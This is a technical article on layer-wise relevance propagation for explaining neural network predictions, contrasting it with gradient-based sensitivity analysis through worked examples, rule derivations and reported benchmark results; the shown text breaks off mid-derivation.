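# Layer-wise relevance propagation, and sensitivity versus decomposition as explanations of neural networks

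## Two questions about one prediction

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a trained neural network by dividing the network's output among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph. Bach, Binder and colleagues proposed it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) as an alternative to sensitivity analysis, an older technique that scores each pixel by how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. Advocates of LRP hold that its explanations are more stable and reflect the model better. But some of the difference between the two methods comes from the different questions they answer about the same prediction, rather than from their quality.

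A neural network consists of layers of small computing units, the neurons. A neuron takes the numbers that the layer below puts out, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation:

$$\text{activation}_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \text{activation}_i \cdot w_{ij} + \text{bias}_j\Big)$$

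A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. In an image classifier, each class usually has its own neuron in the last layer, and that neuron's value is the output score f(x) for the input x. A higher score for "car" counts more strongly toward classifying the image as a car.

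Feature attribution methods give every input feature a number for its part in one prediction. When the features are pixels, the numbers can be shown as colours over the image, producing a heatmap. The older practice of feature selection instead finds the features that matter on average over a whole data set. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) showed why the average can mislead. They trained a classifier to separate one species of iris, *versicolor*, from two others, *setosa* and *virginica*. It labelled a *setosa* flower and a *virginica* flower as not *versicolor* for opposite reasons, since the *setosa* had smaller petals than *versicolor* and the *virginica* had larger ones.

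### Sensitivity and contribution

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the distinction with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity analysis answers the question "what makes this image more/less a car?", while decomposition answers "what makes this image a car?"

Sensitivity analysis rests on the gradient, the list of partial derivatives of f. Each partial derivative is the slope of the score along one feature while all the others stay put. The usual score for feature i is the square of its slope at the actual input:

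$$R_i(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

Some authors use the absolute value instead. Either way, the sign is lost, so the score doesn't show whether raising the feature would increase or decrease the output. Computing the gradient takes little computation, since a single backward pass through the network yields all the slopes.

A decomposition splits the score itself into one signed contribution per feature, also called the feature's relevance, and the contributions have to add up:

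$$\sum_i R_i(x) = f(x)$$

This requirement is called conservation. For a classifier with a decision threshold of zero, Bach and colleagues interpret a positive contribution as evidence for the object's presence and a negative one as evidence against it.

Squared sensitivities also have a meaningful sum. They add up to the squared length of the gradient:

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 = \|\nabla f(x)\|^2$$

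That quantity measures how steeply the score changes around x, and it has no fixed relation to how high the score is. For example, f can be nearly flat around an input with a large score. So sensitivity analysis is also a decomposition, in a sense, but it decomposes a local variation in f rather than its value.

A model with three features, f = 2a − b + 4c, illustrates the difference. For the input a = 3, b = 1, c = 0, the score is 6 − 1 + 0 = 5.

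| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution (weight × value) | Squared sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| b | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Sum | | | 5 | 21 |

Feature c is absent from this input and contributes nothing to the score of 5. It still has by far the highest sensitivity, meaning that a small increase in c would raise the score much more than the same increase in any other feature.

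The 21 can also be derived from a small drop in the score. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) describes sensitivity analysis as a comparison between the input and a point a tiny step downhill from it. With a step of 0.01 times the gradient, that point is (2.98, 1.01, −0.04) and its score is 4.79. The drop of 0.21 splits into 0.04 for a, 0.01 for b and 0.16 for c, which are the squared sensitivities times 0.01. The remaining 4.79 is unexplained, and a smaller step would explain even less of the score, so only the relative sizes of the sensitivities are meaningful.

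If the input changes to a = 0, b = 1, c = 3, the score becomes 11 and the contributions become 0, −1 and 12. The squared sensitivities are still 4, 1 and 16, because a linear model's sensitivities are the same for every input. In a ReLU network the gradient varies, since different inputs switch different neurons off, but it stays constant as long as no neuron switches on or off.

The literature contains both readings of the linear model. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a linear model to motivate gradient maps, and took it as easy to see that the size of a pixel's weight defines the pixel's importance. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) started from the same model but found it more intuitive to count a feature as relevant only if it is present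 and the classifier reacts to it. The algebra is correct in both papers, but "importance" can mean either quantity.

The same paper gives a photographic example. A network classifies an image as "scooter", and the sensitivity heatmap puts high scores on stretches of empty street, while the LRP heatmap marks only scooter-like structures. The paper's explanation is that motorbike-like shapes placed on the street would certainly raise the score. In that case the street is like feature c, because nothing is there now but the network would respond strongly if something appeared.

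The example is helpful, but it is one picture chosen by people who favour LRP, and the explanation claims more than the derivative supports. A partial derivative describes the effect of a tiny change to a single pixel. Painting a motorbike onto the road changes many pixels by a lot, and the slope at the original image may not predict the effect of such a large change. Samek and colleagues also describe the sensitivity map as much noisier than the LRP map. This is a separate criticism, and it counts against sensitivity analysis on its own terms only if the scattered scores are shown to be inaccurate measures of sensitivity.

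Sensitivity analysis can give a score of zero to a feature that determines the class. Baehrens and colleagues describe three clusters of points in a row, where the middle cluster belongs to one class and the outer two to the other. Only the horizontal coordinate matters for the classification. At the centre of the middle cluster, the class probability is at its peak, so the gradient is zero and every feature scores zero. Second derivatives can show that the horizontal direction matters, but not which way to move, since both ways lead out of the class. Where the probability is completely flat, derivatives of every order are zero and can't show which features matter.

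Bach and colleagues add that the gradient at an input need not point towards the nearest place where the classifier changes its decision. It may point towards a nearby peak or trough on the same side of the decision boundary. The gradient can therefore mislead someone who wants to know why the classifier assigned the input to one class rather than the other.

### Why adding up is not enough

Conservation is a weak requirement, because a single equation cannot determine three contributions, let alone a million. Montavon and colleagues give two deliberately silly methods that satisfy it. For every image, one spreads the score evenly over all pixels, and the other gives the whole score to the first pixel. Neither uses the model's weights to divide the score. In the example above, they yield (1.67, 1.67, 1.67) and (5, 0, 0), which both sum to 5.

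Bach and colleagues discuss a rule with a less obvious flaw. It divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each term, so the terms 6, −1 and 0 receive 4.29, 0.71 and 0. This rule uses the weights and the input, gives the absent feature nothing, and conserves the score. But feature b, which lowers the score, receives a positive contribution. No feature can receive a contribution of the opposite sign to the prediction, so the rule can never show evidence against the answer. Bach and colleagues call that unrealistic for many classification problems. They prefer to let each feature keep the sign of its own term.

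A decomposition therefore needs a rule for dividing the score, as well as the requirement that the shares add up. For a linear model with no constant, the natural rule is to give each feature its own term. If the model has a constant, we must also choose how to treat it. For example, the model 2a − b + 4c + 3 gives a score of 8 for the same input. Bach and colleagues divide the constant equally among the features, which gives contributions of 7, 0 and 1. The absent feature c then has a contribution of 1, and feature b, which lowers the score, has a contribution of 0. Another option is to leave out the constant and explain only the remaining 8 − 3 = 5, with contributions of 6, −1 and 0 as before.

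Leaving the constant out amounts to comparing the input with one in which every feature is zero. The input used for comparison is called the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematical choices behind attribution methods, sums up the baseline's role in the question "Compared to what?" In the survey's general form of conservation, the contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. If f(x′) = 0, the baseline is called a root point and the contributions add up to f(x).

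Montavon and colleagues illustrate a good root point with a photograph of a building. The reference is the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky untouched, so that the difference between the two pictures consists of the building alone. Contributions then follow from a first-order Taylor expansion, the standard approximation of a function by its slopes at one point:

$$R_i(x) = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x=\tilde{x}} \cdot (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

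Here x̃ is the root point. Each feature's contribution is the slope at the root point times the feature's displacement from its value there. For a curved function, this omits the higher-order terms, so the contributions no longer sum exactly to the score.

A function usually has many root points, and they can give very different decompositions of the same score. The original model f = 2a − b + 4c is a clear example because it is linear. It has no higher-order terms, so every root point decomposes the score of 5 exactly.

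| Root point (a, b, c) | How one arrives at it | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | set every feature to zero | 6, −1, 0 |
| (2.52, 1.24, −0.95) | take the root nearest to the input | 0.95, 0.24, 3.81 |
| (0.5, 1, 0) | lower only the features that push the score up | 5, 0, 0 |

The second row makes it hard to separate sensitivity cleanly from contribution. With the nearest root as the reference, feature c receives most of the score even though its value is zero, and the contributions are in the ratio 4 : 1 : 16, the same as the squared sensitivities. Montavon and colleagues derive this way of sharing the score for inputs that may take any real value. It is the wrong choice if c is a count, such as the number of wheels in view, because the reference would then contain −0.95 wheels. For inputs that cannot be negative, they restrict the search for a root, which leads to the third row.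 That row matches the silly rule of giving everything to the first feature, but here the result has a justification, because only a has changed from the baseline.

So an absent feature contributes nothing relative to a baseline in which it is also absent. In an image where zero stands for black and the baseline is all black, this formula always gives black pixels a contribution of zero, even when their blackness is what identifies the object.

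The meaning of a zero score is also not fully settled. Bach and colleagues treat f = 0 as the point of greatest uncertainty, which suits a yes-or-no classifier whose threshold is zero. Montavon and colleagues use a score that is never negative, where zero means that the object is absent. Neither reading necessarily applies to a network that chooses among a thousand classes. Such a network commonly turns its scores into probabilities with a formula that depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds 10 to the amount that a decomposition has to distribute.

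Interactions between features create a further difficulty, which Sarpong and Commey show with a function f that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. They apply integrated gradients, a method that averages the slope for each feature along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the change in the feature. From the baseline (0, 0), each slope rises from 0 to 1, so its average is ½ and the scores are (½, ½). From the baseline (1, 0), the first feature doesn't change and the second gets the whole score, giving (0, 1). The output is zero at both baselines, so requiring the baseline to be a root point does not determine which one to use.

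The even split in this example also differs from the effect of removing a feature. Each feature is credited with one half, but setting either to zero lowers the product by the full 1. In a linear model with a zero baseline, a feature's contribution equals the effect of removing it. When features interact, the two can differ, so a reader cannot tell from a contribution of one half alone whether the feature was dispensable or essential. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and that a heatmap should come with a statement of them.

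### When each question is the right one

Someone who wants to change an outcome needs sensitivities. In drug design, for example, chemists start from an existing compound and look for a modification that improves it. Baehrens and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, using counts of 142 molecular substructures as features. They then computed gradients for 4,512 other compounds. Nine of ten substructures known to make compounds mutagenic had positive slopes, and all five known to counteract mutagenicity had negative ones. A chemist may be considering adding a substructure that the compound lacks, and a decomposition with a zero baseline would assign that substructure a contribution of zero.

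Epoxides, one of the harmful substructures, generally raised the predicted risk, but in steroids their gradients were slightly negative, consistent with an immunity of steroids that chemists had already documented. The gradients revealed this exception because they are local, whereas an average over all compounds would have hidden it.

The same paper has a visual version with handwritten digits. For a "two", the gradient indicates which strokes to add and which to erase to turn it into an "eight". The paper's altered digits come from moving step by step in that direction. Some of the eights never turned into twos. The direction was computed only at the original digit and not recalculated along the way, but a gradient is reliable only for small steps.

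Decomposition suits auditing a decision the model has already made. A hospital checking a diagnosis, or a developer who suspects that a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, wants to know which parts of the input contributed to the score, and how much. Decomposition scores, unlike squared slopes, can also be added together and still read as shares of the output. Montavon and colleagues point out that one can therefore total the scores of a pixel's three colour channels, or compare the total for the pixels inside an object's outline with the total for those outside it.

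The two quantities are closely related in ReLU networks without biases. Doubling the input to such a network doubles its output, and the same paper shows that the score then equals the sum of each feature's value times its slope. This product, gradient times input, is a decomposition built directly from the gradient, and it reappears in the mathematics of LRP. The paper describes the product as combining sensitivity with saliency, meaning that a feature scores highly if it is present and the model reacts to it.

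### Earlier work on both questions

Sensitivity analysis is much older than deep learning. Statisticians had long measured how much an estimate changed when they removed one data point, and Montavon and colleagues list medical diagnosis and ecological modelling among the fields where researchers applied gradient scores to learned models. Baehrens and colleagues used the gradient of the class probability as a general way to explain individual predictions. When a classifier had no usable gradient, they approximated it with a smooth substitute. Klaus-Robert Müller co-wrote that paper and later the one that introduced LRP, so the criticism of gradients came partly from a researcher who had promoted them.

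Simonyan and colleagues brought the technique to deep image classifiers. Their saliency map records the absolute slope at each pixel, or the largest of the three channels' absolute slopes in a colour image. They described the pixels with high values as those that need to change least to affect the score most, which answers a sensitivity question. They also expected these pixels to lie on the object, which is closer to the decomposition question. They were partly right. They used saliency maps to seed a segmentation of the image and reached an error of 46.4% in the 2013 round of a large object localisation contest. The winner reached 29.9%, but trained with location labels, which their network never received. Sensitive and contributing pixels evidently overlap a good deal in photographs, despite the counterexample of the street in the scooter picture.

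Montavon and colleagues trace the idea of decomposing a value to the Oaxaca method in econometrics, which splits a gap between two groups, typically in wages, into parts due to separate variables. Bazen and Joutard later extended the method to nonlinear models using the Taylor expansion. In machine learning, Poulin and co-authors (2006), in *Visual Explanation of Evidence with Additive Classifiers*, described ExplainD, a program for classifiers whose score is a sum of pieces of evidence, such as naive Bayes and logistic regression. It displayed the evidence behind a decision and let users see the effect of changing the data, so a biologist using the team's protein-analysis website could ask both questions in one place.

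The output of a deep network is not already written as such a sum. In *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*, Landecker, Thomure and colleagues (2013) handled networks of several layers with a method they called contribution propagation. They used it to uncover unexpected behaviour in networks that had scored well on familiar object-recognition data. Two years later, Bach and colleagues introduced LRP for deep convolutional networks. They defined it by constraints on how relevance may pass from one layer to the next, and left open which formula should satisfy those constraints.

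## How layer-wise relevance propagation works

After a trained network has computed its output, LRP assigns the output neuron a relevance equal to its score f(x) and divides that relevance among the neurons in the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share among that neuron's inputs, and so on down to the pixels. LRP uses the network's weights and the activations from this prediction, and needs no second image or further training.

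### Two sums that conserve relevance

Bach and colleagues describe the division in terms of messages. If neuron i feeds into neuron j in the layer above, the message R with index i←j is the part of j's relevance that goes to i. The messages must satisfy two equations:

$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j \qquad\qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

According to the left equation, a neuron passes on exactly as much relevance as it has. The right equation defines a neuron's relevance as the total of the messages that reach it. Together they keep the total constant from one layer to the next, because adding up all the messages gives the same result in either order:

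$$\sum_j R_j = \sum_j \sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = \sum_i \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j} = \sum_i R_i$$

Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current entering each node equals the current leaving it.

These two equations define LRP, but they don't determine the size of any single message. Bach and colleagues accept that different algorithms can satisfy them and give different explanations. They also mention an optional constraint that an input contributing more to a neuron must not receive a smaller share than one contributing less. Their own formulas satisfy this constraint.

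### The basic rule on a small network

Montavon and colleagues use a network with two inputs and three hidden neurons that is small enough to work through by hand:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

$$f = 0.5\,(h_1 + h_2 + h_3)$$

When neither input is negative, f equals the larger one. The activations of h₁ and h₂ add up to the absolute difference between the inputs, h₃ equals the sum of the inputs, and f is half the total of all three. At the input (3, 1), the hidden activations are 2, 0 and 4, and the output is 3.

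The simplest rule, LRP-0, divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to it. Input i contributes its activation times the connecting weight, and the neuron's total also includes its bias:

$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij} \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j \qquad R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

The output neuron receives 0.5 × 2 = 1 from h₁, nothing from h₂ and 0.5 × 4 = 2 from h₃. LRP therefore divides its relevance of 3 into 1 for h₁, 0 for h₂ and 2 for h₃.

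Next, h₁ divides its relevance of 1 between its inputs. They contributed 3 and −1, which sum to 2, so x₁ receives 3/2 × 1 = 1.5 and x₂ receives −1/2 × 1 = −0.5. h₂ is inactive and passes on no relevance. The inputs of h₃ contributed 3 and 1, which sum to 4, so its relevance of 2 splits into 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. In total, x₁ receives 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 and x₂ receives −0.5 + 0.5 = 0.

Squared sensitivity gives (1, 0) at the same point. The output there equals x₁, so its slope is 1 along x₁ and 0 along x₂.

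Multiplying the slopes by the input values gives (3, 0), the same result as LRP-0. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that LRP-0 is identical to gradient times input in ReLU networks. Only the modified rules below distinguish LRP from the gradient.

In a network with biases, relevance is only approximately conserved. If h₃ had a bias of 1, its sum would be 5. The inputs would receive 3/5 and 1/5 of its relevance, and the bias would receive the remaining 1/5. If the bias were −1, the sum would be 3, and the inputs would receive a total of 4/3 of the neuron's relevance. Bach and colleagues suggest redistributing the difference over the inputs if necessary.

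Once a neuron's relevance is known, LRP divides it according to the terms entering the neuron, without using the activation function again. LRP therefore also works for neurons whose activation function has jumps, which is why Bach and colleagues regard it as more general than methods based on derivatives.

### What a negative relevance means

As in the linear model, positive relevance is evidence for the output and negative relevance is evidence against it. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the example of a classifier for urban scenes, where buildings and cars would receive positive scores and trees negative ones. The sign always refers to the output neuron where propagation starts, which need not be the one for the predicted class. If a network misclassifies a cat as a dog, one can start from the "cat" score to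 see which parts of the input supported the correct class.

Relevance can change sign more than once inside the network. If we make the output weights of h₁ and h₂ negative, the network computes the smaller of the two inputs instead of the larger. At (3, 1) its output is 1, and the hidden relevances are −1, 0 and 2. h₁ passes −1.5 to x₁ and +0.5 to x₂. The relevance passed to x₂ is positive because x₂ reduces h₁, and h₁ lowers the output. h₃ passes 1.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂, so the total input relevances are (0, 1).

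In the original network, x₂ has a relevance of 0 because two messages cancel, −0.5 from h₁ and 0.5 from h₃. Montavon and colleagues describe how to separate them by keeping only the relevance that passes through a chosen neuron. Keeping h₁ alone gives (1.5, −0.5), and keeping h₃ alone gives (1.5, 0.5). In an image classifier, the same filter can select a feature map, a group of neurons that respond to one pattern at different places in the image. The resulting heatmap shows where that pattern affected the prediction. According to Montavon and colleagues, this filtering isn't possible with sensitivity analysis.

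Relevance can be summed over the numbers that represent a word, just as over colour channels or image regions. Samek, Arras and colleagues explain a network that answers written questions about pictures and represents each word as a list of 32 numbers. They sum the relevances of these numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative relevances can cancel in such totals, as the messages to x₂ can. A region with a total of zero may therefore have had no influence, or may contain strong evidence both for and against the output.

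To colour a heatmap, Bach and colleagues divide its scores by the largest absolute score in it, and warn that weak evidence can then look prominent. Dividing instead by the largest score across a set of images keeps their heatmaps comparable.

### Modified sharing rules

LRP-0 can produce very large messages when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron's two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9, the sum is 0.1, so the neuron sends 50 times its relevance to the first input and −49 times to the second. In a ReLU network such a neuron is barely active and often has little relevance, which reduces the effect. Still, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) name division by small values as the main drawback of current LRP methods.

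LRP-epsilon adds a constant ε to the size of the denominator:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The sign counts as +1 when the sum is zero. With ε = 1, the multipliers of 50 and −49 shrink to about 4.5 and −4.5. The ε term absorbs some of the relevance, and a very large ε would absorb nearly all of it.

In the maximum network with ε = 1 in the lower layer, h₁ sends 3/3 = 1 to x₁ and −1/3 to x₂, while h₃ sends 3/5 × 2 = 1.2 to x₁ and 1/5 × 2 = 0.4 to x₂. In total, x₁ receives 2.2 and x₂ about 0.07, so about 0.73 of the original relevance of 3 is lost. h₁ loses a third of its relevance, and h₃ loses a fifth because its sum is larger. Samek, Arras and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the rule removes relevance from neurons whose inputs were weak or contradictory. They use ε = 0.001 for their question-answering network. In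 the maximum network, that value would change the LRP-0 scores by only about 0.001.

LRP-gamma, from Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, increases the positive weights before dividing. For a neuron without a bias, the rule is

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j$$

where w⁺ equals the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 1, positive contributions count double. The contributions 5 and −4.9 become 10 and −4.9, and the multipliers fall to 1.96 and −0.96, without any loss of relevance. In the maximum network, the contributions to h₁ become 6 and −1, which gives messages of 1.2 and −0.2. Those to h₃ are both positive, so their shares stay the same. The result is (2.7, 0.3). The side effect is that evidence against the output counts for less, by an amount that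 depends on the user's choice of γ.

The z-plus rule ignores negative contributions altogether:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, R_j$$

LRP-gamma approaches this rule as γ grows. In the maximum network, the rule passes all of h₁'s relevance of 1 to x₁, and the result is (2.5, 0.5). The rule has no parameter to tune, and no message can exceed the sender's relevance. But when the output is positive, no input can receive negative relevance, even one that is evidence against the prediction.

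It isn't obvious whether x₂ should get a relevance of 0 or 0.5. Setting x₂ to zero leaves the output at 3, which agrees with LRP-0. But if we start from (0, 0), raising x₂ to 1 increases the output by 1 if we do it before raising x₁, and by 0 if we do it after. The 0.5 from z-plus is the average of these two effects, although this agreement doesn't hold for networks in general.

LRP-alpha-beta shares positive and negative contributions separately, so that they cannot cancel in the denominator:

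$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-}\right) R_j$$

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the contributions, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule becomes the z-plus rule when activations are non-negative. With α = 2 and β = 1, the contributions 5 and −4.9 receive multipliers of 2 and −1.

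Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign before β and the condition α + β = 1, so β = 1 in the newer notation is β = −1 in theirs. The older form also permits α = β = ½, which would make the message from h₁ to x₂ 0.5 even though x₂ lowers h₁. The newer form excludes this by requiring β ≥ 0.

The rule does not conserve relevance when a neuron has no negative contributions. With α = 2 and β = 1, h₁ sends 2 and −1 as intended. But h₃ has only positive inputs, so the β part has nothing to distribute and the neuron sends 3 and 1, twice its relevance. The inputs would then receive (5, 0), a total of 5 for an output of 3. An implementation can avoid this by using z-plus for such neurons, which gives (3.5, −0.5).

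The messages for the maximum network at (3, 1) are as follows, with the hidden relevances fixed at 1, 0 and 2.

| Rule in the lower layer | h₁ to x₁, x₂ | h₃ to x₁, x₂ | Relevance of x₁, x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 3, 0 | 3 |
| LRP-epsilon, ε = 1 | 1, −0.33 | 1.2, 0.4 | 2.2, 0.07 | 2.27 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | 1.2, −0.2 | 1.5, 0.5 | 2.7, 0.3 | 3 |
| z-plus | 1, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5 | 3 |

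### Rules for the input layer

LRP-gamma and z-plus assume that the values entering a layer are non-negative. ReLU activations always are, but the network's inputs may not be. Image classifiers, for example, often receive pixel values shifted so that their average is near zero. Montavon and colleagues give two rules for the first layer, both derived from Taylor expansions.

The rule for pixels uses the lowest and highest values that a pixel can take, l and u, where l ≤ 0 ≤ u:

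$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - u_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \left(x_{i'} w_{i'j} - l_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ - u_{i'} w_{i'j}^-\right)}\, R_j$$

Suppose that both inputs of the maximum network can range from 0 to 4. For h₁, the term for x₁ is 3 and the term for x₂ is −1 + 4 = 3, so the two inputs share the relevance of h₁ equally. The final result is (2, 1). The input x₂ receives relevance from h₁ because it could have been as high as 4, which would have suppressed that neuron. In the same way, a black pixel can receive relevance for being black.

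The rule for inputs that can take any real value uses only the squared weights:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\, R_j$$

All the lower-layer weights in the maximum network are 1 or −1, so each hidden neuron divides its relevance evenly and the result is (1.5, 1.5). The input values affect this result only through the hidden relevances.

### Pooling layers and multiplication

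Convolutional networks, the standard type for images, also contain pooling layers, which summarise several neighbouring activations in one number. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal positive weights, so the ordinary rules apply. Max pooling passes on only the largest activation. Bach and colleagues give all the relevance to the largest input, while Montavon and colleagues recommend sharing it in proportion to the activations, because the result then doesn't jump when another input becomes the largest. For a max-pooling unit with two inputs, which computes the same function as the maximum network, the first rule gives (3, 0) at (3, 1) and the second gives (2.25, 0.75).

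Many networks also contain batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages from training. Samek, Arras and colleagues merge this rescaling into the weights of the neighbouring layer before applying LRP.

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs a separate rule for activations that are multiplied together. In long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process text word by word, one neuron acts as a gate and multiplies the signal from another. Researchers have proposed giving all the relevance to the signal neuron, splitting it between the two neurons in proportion to their activations, or splitting it equally. Samek, Arras and colleagues report that the first option was clearly better on standard LSTMs, though others can be better on modified designs. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply activations together and required new rules.

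Montavon and colleagues also advise people to choose or train networks that suit LRP, with few fully connected layers, biases that are zero or negative, and sum pooling instead of max pooling. A developer starting from scratch can follow this advice, but an auditor can't, because they have to explain an existing network.

### Implementation in four steps

Montavon and colleagues compute the z-plus rule for a whole layer in four steps. In the lower layer of the maximum network, the activations are (3, 1) and the relevances from the layer above are (1, 0, 2).

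1. Set the negative weights and the biases to zero and run the layer forwards. The sums for h₁, h₂ and h₃ are 3, 1 and 4.
2. Divide each neuron's relevance by its sum. This gives 1/3, 0 and 1/2.
3. Send these quotients backwards through the same positive weights. The input x₁ collects 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6, and x₂ collects 0 + 1/2 = 1/2.
4. Multiply by the activations. The relevances are 3 × 5/6 = 2.5 and 1 × 1/2 = 0.5.

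Software libraries already perform the third step when they compute gradients, so LRP needs little new code and takes roughly as long as one backward pass. Other rules change the weights in the first and third steps. Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation* describes this general version for the Julia programming language, with a small constant added in the division. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* documents a Python library in which a rule temporarily replaces a layer's gradient computation, so a user who requests a gradient receives relevances.

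### Different rules at different depths

Early applications used one rule throughout the network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a composite strategy that later became common. It uses LRP-epsilon with a small ε, or LRP-0, in the fully connected layers near the output and LRP-alpha-beta in the convolutional layers below. In the lowest layer or layers, it uses the pixel rule or an even split, known as the flat rule. The flat rule makes the heatmap coarser because it marks the whole area a neuron responds to rather than single pixels within it. Zennit includes ready-made combinations of this kind, such as EpsilonGammaBox and EpsilonPlusFlat.

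Different layers use different rules because no single rule works well at every depth. LRP-0 has the same noise as the gradient, which becomes severe in deep networks, so it is unsuitable for a long stack of convolutional layers. The z-plus rule avoids this noise but discards evidence against the output, and in layers near the output this evidence helps distinguish one class from another.

The z-plus rule can assign most of the relevance to the wrong input, as it does in the network for the smaller of two inputs. At (3, 1), the output equals x₂. Using z-plus in both layers ignores h₁, because its output weight is negative, and assigns the whole relevance of 1 to h₃. The inputs then receive (0.75, 0.25), with most of the relevance on x₁. If we use LRP-0 at the top and z-plus only below, h₁ has a relevance of −1, which goes to x₁. The result is (0.5, 0.5), which at least no longer favours the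 wrong input.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues found a similar problem in a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat. When they applied one rule to every layer, the heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" marked mostly the same areas. Each heatmap concentrated on the matching animal when they used the composites that don't apply LRP-alpha-beta in the upper layers.

They then tested the strategy on about 10,000 photos from Pascal VOC and 50,000 from ImageNet, in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. They scored each heatmap by multiplying the share of positive relevance inside the box by the ratio of image area to box area. A heatmap that spreads relevance evenly scores 1.

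| Rule | Pascal VOC | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, four versions | 2.48 to 2.72 | 1.70 to 1.90 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| LRP-alpha-beta throughout, α = 2 | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| LRP-alpha-beta throughout, α = 1 | 1.49 | 1.61 |

On Pascal VOC, where images often contain several kinds of object, the composites clearly perform best. The ImageNet result is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, since two of the four composites do no better than LRP-alpha-beta with α = 2. Without the correction for box size, that rule places 71% of its positive relevance inside the box, while three of the four composites place about 69% there. The composites' advantage on ImageNet therefore comes mainly from images with small objects.

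The measure also assumes that the networks rely on the object rather than its surroundings. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or everything else, and the score for the correct class fell more when they covered the object. This supports using boxes as a rough standard, but it cannot show whether a heatmap marks the right parts of the object.

The composite strategy is not always best. Samek, Arras and colleagues used LRP-alpha-beta with α = 1 and β = 0 in every layer of the image-processing part of their question-answering network, because it had scored better than a composite in earlier tests. They also report that LRP-epsilon worked well for a convolutional network that classifies text. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest starting with α = 1 and β = 0 in all hidden layers and, if an objective measure of explanation quality exists, trying other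 combinations to see which scores highest. This is sensible engineering, but a high score on the measure used to select the rules is not independent evidence that the explanation is right.

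## What the mathematics establishes

Bach and colleagues chose LRP's sharing rules by judgement, subject to conservation of relevance. Montavon and colleagues later described that choice as mainly heuristic and proposed deep Taylor decomposition as a theoretical justification. It treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the activations in the layer below, and splits that function using a first-order Taylor expansion around a root point specific to that neuron.

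Expanding the whole network at once is less practical than expanding one neuron at a time, because a short formula gives the root for a single neuron. For the whole network, the search for the nearest root is slow and may fail, because the problem may not be convex. In large networks the nearest root also tends to look identical to the original image, as Montavon and colleagues note, so a viewer learns nothing from the difference between the two.

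### From a Taylor expansion to the z-plus rule

Suppose first that the relevance of neuron j equals its activation, and that the activation is positive. To find a root, we start at the input x and move along some direction v until the activation reaches zero. The root is x̃ = x − tv, and setting the neuron's sum to zero there gives t = R_j / Σ v_i w_ij. The first-order term for input i is the slope w_ij times the displacement:

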